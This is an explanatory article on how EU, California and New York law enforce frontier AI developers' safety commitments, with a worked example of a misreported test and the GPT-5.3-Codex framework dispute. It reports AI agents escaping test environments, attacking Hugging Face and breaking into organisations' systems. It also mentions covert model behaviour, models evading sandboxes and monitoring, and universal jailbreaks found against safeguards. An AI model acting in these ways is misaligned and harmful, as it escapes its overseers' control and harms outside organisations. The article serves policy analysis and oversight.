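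The title could still matter in a dispute, because a company that ignored the letter might argue that it had mistaken it for a voluntary request and so had not been negligent. The argument looks weak, since an Article 91 request must state its legal basis and a company of this size has lawyers who can check it. It would be weaker still after a second request, which may be one reason for the sequence Euractiv describes. The Office could avoid the question by dropping "simple" from its letters to model providers.

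### The replies and the questions that followed

The Commission made its first requests for information after several incidents over the summer. In July, an agent running on two OpenAI models left its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* describes both cases and quotes a Commission spokesman, who said on 1 September that the Commission was in "close contact" with both companies. He did not say whether either had received a request.

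By mid-October the Commission was naming the recipients, which cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* identified as OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Euronews, as relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), the Office had sent them requests about the two incidents after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient. These may not have been new requests, since Virkkunen, speaking in Dublin, listed their subjects as security, external evaluation and monitoring, the same as in August.

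ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported that Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon the companies had answered the first request and the Office was analysing their replies. On Friday 6 November the Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions, asking how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe and which models were involved. Virkkunen said both companies had filed incident reports, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press.

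As of early December, there appears to be no public account of what the replies contain, and the Commission has not announced any finding against a company based on them. The Commission describes requests for information as a stage before any formal investigation, so Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* overstates the October step by calling it an investigation. Virkkunen told ECO in November that a formal investigation remained possible.

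OpenAI and Anthropic may have a legal reason to resist some questions, because some lawyers say the Act covers only models on the market, and the agents that escaped were in testing. On that reading, a company could argue that details of the escape are not "necessary" to assess compliance. A Commission official told the press that the rules do not apply during testing but start to apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. The Office can hardly decide whether an incident affected the EU market without asking what happened, and questions about the security of models already on sale don't depend on whether the Act covers models in testing.

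### What written answers can reveal

A request is most useful where a framework is vague. If a company has promised to use outside evaluators "where appropriate", the Office can ask which evaluators tested a given model before release, on what dates and with what access. If the company names an evaluator, the Office can check with that evaluator. If the company says no outside evaluator tested the model, the Office can compare that answer with the Model Report and ask for the reasons. A false answer is itself an infringement, and may be easier to prove than a breach of the framework.

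Sending similar questions to several developers also helps the Office judge whether each one's approach is adequate. If four companies review suspicious use of their models within a day and a fifth takes two weeks, the Office has a reason to question the fifth company's approach, even if its framework allows the delay.

A company answering an information request chooses what to send, and broad questions give it more choice. If asked how it monitors its models, it can reply with its monitoring policy, which may accurately describe a procedure that staff often skip. To test whether staff follow the procedure, the Office would do better to ask for records and pick the sample itself. It could request a list of every safety alert in July, choose 20 at random and demand the complete file on each. If staff had failed to review 15% of the alerts on time, the sample would have about a 96% chance of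 including at least one such case, whereas five files chosen by the company might include none.

Even then, the Office has to trust that the list is complete. The threat of a fine discourages a company from leaving things out only if the Office could find the omission. It therefore needs sources outside the company's control, such as employees, evaluators or the victims of an incident. Mätzler reports that the Office has launched a whistleblower tool, a complaint tool and a reporting channel for downstream providers, the businesses that build products on someone else's model. According to the Mondaq briefing, a well-supported complaint from one of these businesses can lead to a request for information.

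A company can also be mistaken about its own conduct. Virkkunen told ECO that companies are sometimes unaware of what their agents are doing. If a company searched its records properly and reported four escapes when there had been six, its answer would be wrong but probably not negligent, so a fine would be unlikely. If the other two escapes later came to light, the Office would still learn something useful about the company's monitoring.

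Some powers that would help here apply only to AI systems. Under Article 75a, officials supervising a system can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records, question staff and order it to preserve data. Article 91 gives them none of these powers over a model provider. An inspection concerning ChatGPT might turn up documents about the underlying model, and Article 75a lets the Office use what it collects for the purposes of the whole Act, which seems to include the duties on models. OpenAI would probably object if it thought the model was the real target. Without an inspection, the Office can send another request or, if it doubts what a company says about a model's abilities, demand access to the model and test it.

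## EU model evaluations, corrective orders and fines

If documents and written answers do not resolve the AI Office's doubts, the European Commission can test a model, require changes to it, remove it from the EU market and fine its provider. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) dates these powers from 2 August 2026. The procedural rules for using them took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. As of early December 2026, the Commission has announced no evaluation, corrective order or fine under these powers, so no court has interpreted them.

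| Step | Trigger | Who decides | What the company must do | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint (Article 89) | A business that builds on the model alleges a breach | The Commission, on whether to pursue it | Nothing yet | An ineligible complainant or too little evidence |
| Qualified alert (Article 90) | The scientific panel suspects an EU-wide risk, or thinks a model belongs in the systemic-risk category | A majority of the panel | Nothing yet | A failed vote, or a Commission decision not to act |
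| Evaluation (Article 92) | Answers to information requests fall short, or the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk | The AI Office, after consulting the AI Board | Give access to the model, if necessary at the level its own staff have | Full answers, if doubt about compliance is the only ground |
| Measures (Article 93) | Mainly a documentation breach, or a serious concern after an evaluation | The Commission | Fix, restrict or withdraw the model | Commitments that the Commission accepts |
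| Fine (Article 101) | A breach of the Act, or a failure to cooperate | The Commission, after hearing the company | Pay | No proof of intent or negligence, or the five-year time limit |
| Court review | The company challenges the decision | The EU Court of Justice | Argue its case | The company drops the case |

### Complaints and alerts

Article 89 (reproduced by ai-act-law.eu) allows the AI Office to monitor whether providers comply with the Act and adhere to approved codes. Downstream providers may also complain of an infringement, but must describe the facts and say which provisions they think the provider broke. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) takes complaints about Articles 53 to 55, which include the safety duties.

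Complainants must give their names. The Commission handles complaints confidentially, but a small firm whose only product runs on one company's model may still hesitate to report that company. A customer is also unlikely to know whether a developer ran a particular test in-house, though it might notice that a model behaves differently from its documentation. The Commission must examine a complaint but doesn't have to open a case. If it opens one and later finds no grounds for a fine, it must let the complainant comment before closing the case.

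The Commission appointed the scientific panel's 60 independent experts in June 2026 for renewable two-year terms. According to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel, and its members include Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald, who both worked on the Code's safety chapter. The European Commission's *Article 90* lets the panel send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk category. An alert needs a simple majority of all members, or 31 votes on a full panel, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025).

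After an alert, the Commission must inform the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission may then use any of its powers, including information requests and evaluations, or take no action. The first ground for an alert is that a model poses a risk, so the panel could not issue one merely because a company had skipped a step in its framework. It would have to explain why skipping the step made the model dangerous.

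So far the panel has mainly given advice. It met on 9 October to discuss loss-of-control incidents, models whose reasoning is becoming harder to monitor, and AI systems that help build their successors. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, it then supplied questions for the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. There appears to be no public record of a qualified alert.

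### Testing a model

According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office can evaluate a model to check compliance when the information it has requested is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks at EU level, particularly after a qualified alert. A company can avoid a compliance evaluation by answering the Office's questions fully, but it cannot avoid a systemic risk investigation this way, and the Office need not request information before starting one. In both cases the Office must consult the AI Board but does not need its agreement.

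Before requesting access, the Office may hold a structured dialogue with the company about its internal tests and safeguards. The access request must give reasons and contain much the same details as an information request.

The European Commission's procedural rules let it request much deeper access than a paying customer gets. The Commission can ask for source code, model weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. It can ask for every level of access that the company's own employees have, and more. The company may not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation, such as slowing the model down until a long test becomes impossible.

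The Commission can also require the company to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do, because a company that saw the test questions could train its next model to handle them.

The access must be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation. The Office might need only the public version of a model to check whether a filter blocks questions about pathogens, but it would need a version that the company does not sell to find out what the model could do without the filter.

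An evaluation can show what a model can do now, but not which tests the company ran before releasing it. For evidence of past conduct, the Office still depends mostly on documents, which it can demand under Article 91.

The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing. It can choose them through an open call, a standing list or ordinary procurement, or directly from the scientific panel. Each expert must declare any interests and keep what they learn confidential. When judging an expert's independence, the Commission must consider shared ownership, management or staff, earlier appointments by the Commission, and contracts with any provider in at least the previous 12 months.

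That last criterion could be hard to meet, because the people with the most experience of testing frontier models often gained it by working with the companies that make them. The rules only require the Commission to take contracts with those companies into account, so it can still appoint someone who has one. A company may object to an expert, but the Commission can end the appointment on that basis only if the objection proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert doesn't meet the criteria.

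The Commission must also check an expert's information security, and recent events suggest that this check matters. Punto Informatico reports that the recent loss-of-control incidents Virkkunen listed to the panel in October included some at independent evaluation organisations.

### Measures, interim orders and commitments

The European Commission's *Article 93* lists three kinds of measure that the Commission may request "where necessary and appropriate":

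- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the EU representatives of foreign providers;
- safeguards against a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about one;
- restricting the sale of the model, withdrawing it or recalling it.

The first item omits Article 55, which contains the safety duties. Read literally, Article 93 would let the Commission ask a company to withdraw a model without evaluating it first, but would require an evaluation before the Commission could ask for a smaller safety fix. The drafters are very unlikely to have intended this. The Commission would struggle to defend a withdrawal as "necessary" when a smaller fix would have been enough, so in practice it would probably evaluate a model before taking either step. Although Article 93 uses the word "request", a company that ignores a request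 risks a fine.

The procedural rules also let the Commission order interim measures before opening proceedings, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence appears to show one before a full investigation. Articles 90 to 93 and 101 do not mention interim measures, so a company subject to them might argue that the Commission had given itself a power that the Act does not provide.

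During a structured dialogue, a company can offer to reduce a systemic risk. The Commission can then make the offer binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action.

### The company's defence, the fine and the Court

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* shows that the Act takes its general procedural rights from Article 18 of the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance. Under Article 18, an authority must tell a company the exact grounds for a measure and, unless the matter is urgent, give it at least ten working days to respond before imposing the measure.

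The procedure for fines gives companies more protection. The Commission opens proceedings, sends the company its preliminary findings and allows at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages plus annexes. It may ignore late submissions. The company can see the documents cited in the findings, with other people's business secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can see almost the whole file if they agree to keep it confidential, but not the internal documents of the Commission, the AI Board or the scientific panel.

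The European Commission may fine a provider that intentionally or negligently does any of the following:

- infringes the relevant provisions of the Act;
- fails to comply with an information request, or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information;
- fails to carry out a measure under Article 93;
- refuses access for an evaluation.

The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

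A company can challenge a fine before the EU Court of Justice, which has "unlimited jurisdiction" over the fine and can therefore set a different amount, including a higher one.

### A worked case: the test that may not have happened

Company A, a fictional signatory, promises in its framework to run a cyberattack test on the final version of every model before release. With its safety filters off, the model must try to break into 50 simulated networks. Company A releases a model on 1 March 2027 and files its Model Report the same day. According to the report, the model broke into 6 of the 50 networks, which is below the tier at which the framework requires extra safeguards.

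A reviewer at the AI Office notices that the five sample outputs in the report come from a mid-January version of the model, six weeks before training ended. In an informal dialogue, Company A says that it also tested the final version but attached the wrong samples. The Office then sends an Article 91 request for the complete logs, a list of every version tested and the minutes of the release decision. Company A repeats this explanation in its formal reply and sends minutes that mention the test, but says it can't find the logs.

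The Office still lacks proof of what it suspects. Because the answers are insufficient, it may evaluate the model. The Office consults the AI Board, and the Commission adopts a decision requiring Company A to provide the final version of the model, without filters, by a certain date. If Company A refused, the Commission could fine it for the refusal alone.

The Commission's experts repeat the test, and the model breaks into 17 of the 50 networks. If both sides had tested the same model in the same way, a gap this wide would arise by chance less than 2% of the time. The result casts doubt on the Model Report, but Company A can reply that the experts used better prompts or gave the model more time. The result also does not show whether Company A tested the final version in February. The Office sends another request, for records of the computing power such a test would have used, and finds that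 no run of that size took place.

The new result also puts the model above the tier, so the Commission can request the missing safeguards or restrict sales until the company adds them. Company A might offer to add them, rerun the test and let the Office inspect its logs for the next three models. If the Commission accepted the offer and made it binding, the case would probably end without a fine. The Commission could reopen the case if Company A broke these commitments.

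To fine a company, the Commission must show a breach of the Act itself, because Article 101 does not list breaking the framework or the Code as a ground. The Commission would argue that Company A never tested its final model for cyberattack ability, and so did not evaluate the model and assess its risks as Article 55 requires. Company A would answer that its January test and its other work were enough. This defence might succeed, even though the company had broken its framework, if the two versions had been nearly identical and the company had recorded its reasons for relying on the January test. The gap between 6 and 17 makes the defence weak here.

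The false reply is easier to punish because the Commission could fine Company A for supplying incorrect information without deciding whether the January test satisfied Article 55. The company said in answer to a formal request that it had tested the final version, and the computing records contradict this. It is less clear whether the Commission could fine the company on the same ground for the Model Report, which it filed without a request. Article 101 mentions incorrect information in the same sentence as Article 91 requests, and Company A would argue that the provision covers only replies to such requests.

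The Commission must also find that the company acted intentionally or negligently. What it finds about the people involved would decide this:

- If a manager knew that the team had skipped the test and approved the reply anyway, the breach was intentional.
- If staff confused the two versions and nobody checked before answering a formal request, the company did not mean to mislead, but it was probably negligent.
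- If the company had run the test, stored the logs properly and lost them in a fire, it would not be at fault and the Commission could not fine it.

The EU Court of Justice has interpreted the same words, "intentionally or negligently", in data-protection law. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), it held that an authority can fine a company that could not have been unaware that its conduct broke the rules, even if its management knew nothing about the conduct. If the Court reads the AI Act the same way, Company A could not escape a fine by showing that nobody had told its directors.

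When setting a fine, the Commission considers the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement and must take Code commitments into account. Article 101 does not specify whether those commitments should raise or lower the fine. Company A could argue that signing the Code showed good faith, and the Commission could reply that the company broke a voluntary promise. An appeal to the Court could come years after the model's release, because the Commission normally has five years from the breach to impose a fine, and up to ten if it keeps investigating.

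The case depends entirely on the reviewer noticing the wrong version in five samples. If Company A had produced samples from the final version after the event and attached those, the Office might never have asked.

### Hungary's plan for EU teams inside AI companies

Hungary wants EU evaluators to work inside AI companies. Evaluators already inside Company A in February would have known whether it ran the test. On 1 December 2026, Zoltán Tanács, Hungary's minister for science and technology, promoted the idea on his way into a meeting of EU ministers in Brussels, according to 444's *Tanács Zoltán* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The proposed Frontier AI Safety Team (FAST) of EU experts would join companies' work while a model was still in development and testing. The team could assess the model's risks, intervene and, if necessary, slow or stop its development.

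The idea comes from an informal paper that Hungary circulated in October. Politico saw the paper, and Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave* relays Politico's account. Hungary wanted the evaluators to be independent and to have security clearance in advance. It also wanted a network of national contact points for cases in which a company loses control of a model.

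Tanács noted that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had just published an essay with similar ideas, such as involving outside experts in development and testing. But Tanács argued that companies' voluntary promises were not enough and that governments had to take the initiative.

Existing law already allows part of FAST. The Commission can demand the same access that a company's employees have, and the procedural rules don't limit how long an evaluation may last. But it can start an evaluation only on one of the two grounds in Article 92, so it could not routinely place a team in every company. The Commission also does not plan to apply the rules to models in testing, unless one escapes and affects the EU market. Article 93 lets the Commission keep a model off the market but does not mention stopping its development. FAST would therefore probably need new legislation. Even then,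 a company that trains its models in the United States could refuse to let the team in, and the EU's main leverage would be over the company's sales in Europe.

Other ministers at the meeting supported international cooperation on AI safety, but press reports do not mention any who endorsed FAST. Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic*, a Greek summary of Politico's report, quotes the French minister, Anne Le Hénanff, as saying that Europe should play an important role in creating a framework. Estonia's minister, Liisa-Ly Pakosta, called for a global understanding of new risks such as autonomous weapons, and Virkkunen spoke mainly about cybersecurity. According to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*, Poland's representative wanted more investment, and Germany's said Europe needed to catch up with the leading developers. Finland and Estonia came closer to Hungary's position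 in a letter before the first EU leaders' summit on AI, which asked for an independent European capacity to evaluate the most advanced models, though Calea Europeană does not report that they asked for permanent teams.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter to EU leaders from The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, three organisations that work on AI policy. They want the Commission to use its existing powers and follow its information requests with evaluations, removal from the market and fines. They also note that the most demanding duties rely on companies' own declarations, and want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results, including in cases like Company A's missing test.

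The AI Office is looking at a milder version of Hungary's idea. On 27 November it announced an online workshop for January 2027 on "embedded evaluations", in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to a company's models, staff and documents over an extended period. The European Commission's *Call for participants* does not mention Hungary or a power to stop development. Its questions include how long the evaluators should stay, what they may publish, and on what grounds a company could delay or redact their findings. It also covers cooling-off periods and rotation, since evaluators who work alongside a company's staff for months may find it harder to criticise them. The AI Office had already held a workshop on the baseline requirements for any outside evaluator. The report from that workshop, the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators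 of General-Purpose AI models*, covers evaluators' qualifications and independence.

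## State penalties for breaking or misdescribing a published framework

Under California and New York law, a developer can be taken to court for breaking its written promises, but the states cannot test its models as the European Commission can. Section 22757.12 of California's Business and Professions Code, added by the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The law sets ten subjects that the framework must cover, and the company decides what to promise on each. A company that promises to test its models for cyberattack ability every three months breaks California law if it tests them every six months, even though a competitor that promised yearly tests could comply by testing once a year.

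### The four grounds for a penalty

Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a large frontier developer faces a civil penalty if it:

- fails to publish or transmit a compliant document that the law requires;
- makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, its management of that risk, or its compliance with its framework;
- fails to report a critical safety incident;
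- fails to comply with its own framework.

The required documents are the framework, a transparency report for each new or substantially modified model, summaries of internal-use risks for Cal OES, and a written justification for any material change to the framework. A framework that omitted one of the ten subjects would not comply, but one that covered it in a single bland sentence might, since the company only has to describe how it "approaches" the subject.

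The rule on statements, in section 22757.12(e), covers more than official filings, so it could apply to a blog post or an interview. It also makes a broken promise harder to hide, because a large developer must summarise in each transparency report the risk assessments it carried out under its framework, their results, how outside evaluators were involved and any other steps it took to fulfil the framework. A company that skipped a promised test must either admit it or publish a summary that may mislead. If it blacks out part of the report, for example to protect trade secrets, it must keep the full version for five years.

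The rule exempts a company's statement if it was both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, so an honest but careless claim is not exempt. The exemption covers only statements. A company that breaks its framework by honest mistake has still broken it, though the mistake might reduce the penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation.

Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. If the Attorney General decides not to act, people injured by a model, rival companies, watchdog groups and Cal OES cannot use this section to get a ruling on whether a company followed its framework. The act leaves the state's other laws in place, and California has sued OpenAI under general law.

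### Where New York differs

New York's Attorney General can sue on the same four grounds from 1 January 2027. The rule on false statements and its good-faith exception in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* match California's almost word for word.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| What the framework must describe | How the developer "approaches" ten subjects | "In detail", how it "handles" the same ten |
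| When a missing incident report becomes a violation | After 15 days | After 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Blaming someone else for harm | Not mentioned | The developer may argue that another person or factor was responsible |
| Conflict with a federal contract | The act gives way if the conflict is strict | Not mentioned |
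| Fines without a lawsuit | None | $1,000 a day from DIGIT for a missing or false disclosure statement |

The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* identifies the RAISE Act's provision on blaming someone else as a difference from California's law. The provision is unlikely to help a company accused of skipping a test, because it concerns responsibility for harm, and the state does not have to show harm to prove that a company broke its framework. It could matter more when a court decides how severe a violation was.

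California's exception for federal contracts could have a larger effect. If a company promised in its framework never to supply a model without a certain filter, then signed a defence contract that required it to remove the filter, it could argue that California's act did not apply where it conflicted with the contract. The company could not base that argument on New York's text, although it might be able to make one under federal law.

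New York's original act had a weaker rule on false statements. According to the National Law Review, it prohibited developers from "knowingly" making false or materially misleading statements in documents produced under the act. If a company had reported that outside evaluators spent 200 hours on a model when they spent 20, because an employee misread a spreadsheet, the state would have had to prove that the company knew the figure was wrong. Under the final wording, the state only has to prove that the figure was materially false, and the company can then argue that its mistake was reasonable. The amendment that changed the wording also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original level, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

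### What the Attorney General would have to prove

These are civil cases, so the Attorney General would ordinarily need to show only that the claims were more likely true than not. In a false-statement case, the state would have to prove that:

- the company made a statement on one of the subjects that the rule covers;
- the statement was false or misleading;
- the error was material, meaning roughly that it was important enough to matter.

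The company could then rely on the good-faith exception. Neither statute specifies who has to prove good faith, but courts often put that burden on the party claiming an exception.

To prove that a company broke its framework, the Attorney General would have to identify a commitment, show that it applied to the model in question and show that the company did not keep it. How hard this is depends heavily on how the company worded the commitment. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains some commitments whose breach would be easier to prove and others whose breach would be harder to prove.

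One vague promise is OpenAI's commitment not to deploy a model with "High" capability, its second-highest risk level, until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, assesses whether the safeguards are sufficient, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that testers hired to attack one of the safeguards found six complete "universal jailbreaks", methods of getting past it on a whole set of prohibited requests. The UK AI Security Institute built a jailbreak in about ten hours that worked on 78% of a set of prohibited cyber requests when allowed up to 200 tries. OpenAI still judged the risk to be sufficiently minimised, partly because jailbreaks are hard to find and its monitoring could catch people who used them. An Attorney General who disagreed would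 have had little proof of a broken promise, because the promise left that judgement to OpenAI.

OpenAI's promise to run automated tests on every covered model before deployment is much more precise. The company also promises to report the results to its Safety Advisory Group. To prove a breach, the Attorney General would need the model's release date and the test records. If the earliest record dated from a week after release, OpenAI would have broken its promise whether or not the model was dangerous. The company could argue that the model wasn't covered, since the group decides ambiguous cases, but the framework gives "every frontier model" planned for external release as an example of a covered deployment.

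When a promise is vague, a false-statement case may be easier to win than a case for breaking the promise. Suppose the committee advised that a model's safeguards were inadequate, the leadership overruled it, and the company then announced that its experts were satisfied. The framework allows the leadership to overrule the committee, so the company might not have broken it, but the announcement would still be false. To prove that, the Attorney General would need to see the committee's advice, and would probably learn of it only from an employee or through an investigation.

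### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. It was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level but could not rule it out.

Within days, the Midas Project, a group that tracks AI companies' safety commitments, alleged that OpenAI had broken its framework and therefore the law. The case depended on one entry in a table. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, described it as a possible first test of SB 53.

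The table in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists the risks that a model poses at each level in one column and the safeguards it needs in another. For a model with High cybersecurity capability, the safeguards include protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment". Misalignment here means that the model works against its developers, for example by deceiving them or sabotaging their research. The safeguards column contains no further condition. But in the risk column, OpenAI wrote that a model able to get around its sandboxes and monitoring could threaten OpenAI's control "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction.

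OpenAI argued that the condition in the risk column also applied to the safeguard. In the system card, it wrote that it had "recently realized" its wording was ambiguous and might suggest that every model with High cybersecurity capability needed the protection. It said it had meant to require the protection only for models that also had long-range autonomy, and would clarify this in future versions. A spokesperson told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy, based on indirect tests and the judgement of internal experts, and that OpenAI was confident it complied with SB 53.

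The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not be sure the model lacked this ability, because a less advanced predecessor already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. The article also gives the Midas Project's own account of the dispute.

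The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, including those on AI safety, but could not confirm or deny any investigation.

The critics seem to have the better reading of the text. The framework's second table, for risks that OpenAI is still researching, already calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if a model has both long-range autonomy and High capability in any main category. If the cybersecurity entry applied only to models with long-range autonomy, it would add very little. OpenAI can reply that the safeguards column is headed "guidelines", but the entry on misalignment begins with "Require".

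The facts are more evenly balanced. OpenAI admitted in the system card that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy. It had been monitoring its staff's use of its models for five months, but only after the fact, and it acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a formal safeguards report on internal deployment. It also described the model as showing improved "long-horizon autonomy" in simulated attacks. But the model failed 3 of the 15 attack scenarios and solved none of the multi-stage challenges in CyScenarioBench, a separate outside test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found low but nonzero rates of covert behaviour.

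If a court accepted the critics' reading, OpenAI's main remaining defense would be that it had not deployed the model internally on a large scale. It could not defend itself by saying it had intended a different meaning, because the good-faith exception does not cover violations of a framework. A false-statement case based on the same facts would be weak, since OpenAI published both its interpretation and the limits of its monitoring.

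In July, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported that some experts again doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguard. By then, OpenAI had published its Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote partly for California's law. Anyone alleging a breach after that would first have to show that the safeguard was part of the framework the law enforces.

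### The incentive to promise little

Because exact commitments are the easiest to enforce, a cautious lawyer would advise a company to remove numbers and deadlines from its framework.

xAI's experience shows what a company risks by being exact. In August 2025, it published a framework that prohibited it from deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, according to Gallagher, it released a coding model that scored 71.9%. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. SB 53 was not yet in force, but a similar breach today would give an Attorney General a published limit, a score above it and a release date. Apart from the question of which models the limit covered, there would be little to argue about.

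Google's compliance with a vaguer promise has been harder to check. Its framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026, Google updated a mode of its Gemini 3 model, which then scored 84.6% on one reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, Google said that those for the older model applied, and later that it had run additional ones. The higher score looks like a material increase, but Google's claim to have run more evaluations is hard for outsiders to dispute because it has not published them.

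Anthropic may have gone furthest in separating what it promises from what the law can enforce. Its Responsible Scaling Policy previously committed the company to pausing if a model reached a dangerous level of capability before the matching safeguards were ready. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with it. Gallagher describes this document as much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards for them. In February 2026, Anthropic revised the Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped the pledge to pause.

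If the compliance framework is the only one that counts under SB 53, the state could not have penalised Anthropic for breaking the pledge even while it was in place. An Attorney General could argue that Anthropic has two frameworks and must follow both, because the act defines a frontier AI framework as documented protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks, and the Responsible Scaling Policy seems to fit. Anthropic could reply that the act requires "a" framework and that it has published one for the purpose. This dispute matters less for the rule on false statements, which covers any statement about how a company manages catastrophic risk. Anthropic could face a penalty for falsely claiming to follow its voluntary policy, whichever document counts as its framework under the act.

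### Changing a framework

A company can also get out of a commitment by changing its framework. SB 53 requires a large developer to review its framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material modification, to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. New York's rule is the same. Neither state requires approval or advance notice of changes, and neither prohibits a company from weakening its commitments.

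A company has 30 days to publish a change to its framework, and the statute does not expressly settle which version applies in the meantime. Suppose a company's published framework requires an outside evaluation before each release. On 1 March, the board removes the requirement, on 2 March the company releases a model without an outside evaluation, and on 31 March it publishes the new framework with its reasons. The company would say that it complied with the framework in force on the day of the release. The Attorney General could answer that the company must follow the framework it publishes, and that leaving the old version on its website for four weeks misled the public. That answer seems strong, but requiring companies to publish a change before it takes effect would remove the problem.

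The rule does impose some limits. A change to the framework cannot excuse an earlier breach, and the company must still cover all ten subjects. The justification for a change is also a public statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk, so a company could face a penalty for lying if it blamed new research when its real reason was a launch date. But "our competitors do not do this" would be an acceptable justification if it were true.

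OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to lower its own requirements, without amending the framework, if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. A regulator could easily check whether OpenAI had made the announcement, but would find the judgement about overall risk much harder to challenge.

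### The case for enforcing companies' own promises

According to Gallagher's summary, the policy analyst Dean Ball considers SB 53's lack of prescribed standards arguably a strength. He argues that AI is changing too quickly for legislators to define the best safety practices, and that people who understand the technology should take the lead. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute gives his argument some support. Ten months after publishing its framework, OpenAI could not measure an ability that it said one of its main safeguards depended on. If a legislature had written a test for long-range autonomy into law in 2025, it might well have chosen a bad one.

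There is a similar argument for letting companies revise their frameworks. If they could never weaken a commitment, they would have even more reason to keep it vague from the start, and they would be slower to correct mistakes. A company that can openly change an unworkable rule and explain why also has less excuse for quietly ignoring it.

Strict promises may not work as intended, either. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it created "enormous" pressure to declare that the company's systems lacked dangerous capabilities, because finding one could force a costly slowdown. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. Still, a law that turned such promises into fixed duties would increase that pressure on companies, which run most of the tests themselves.

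Publication has also had some effect. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI only because OpenAI's framework and system card were both public. Even Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, said the law lets a company choose its own plan and change it, as long as the company communicates honestly about it. He meant this as a criticism of OpenAI for failing to meet such modest requirements. However, OpenAI had published its framework voluntarily before SB 53 existed, so the law added only a possible penalty to the accusation.

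These are good reasons not to write detailed tests into a statute, but they do not address the criticism about vagueness. Ball's argument depends on companies using their expertise to write demanding frameworks, but according to Gallagher, the framework Anthropic wrote for the law is weaker than the one it already had. Checking compliance more closely would not help much, since a company can easily follow a framework that requires little.

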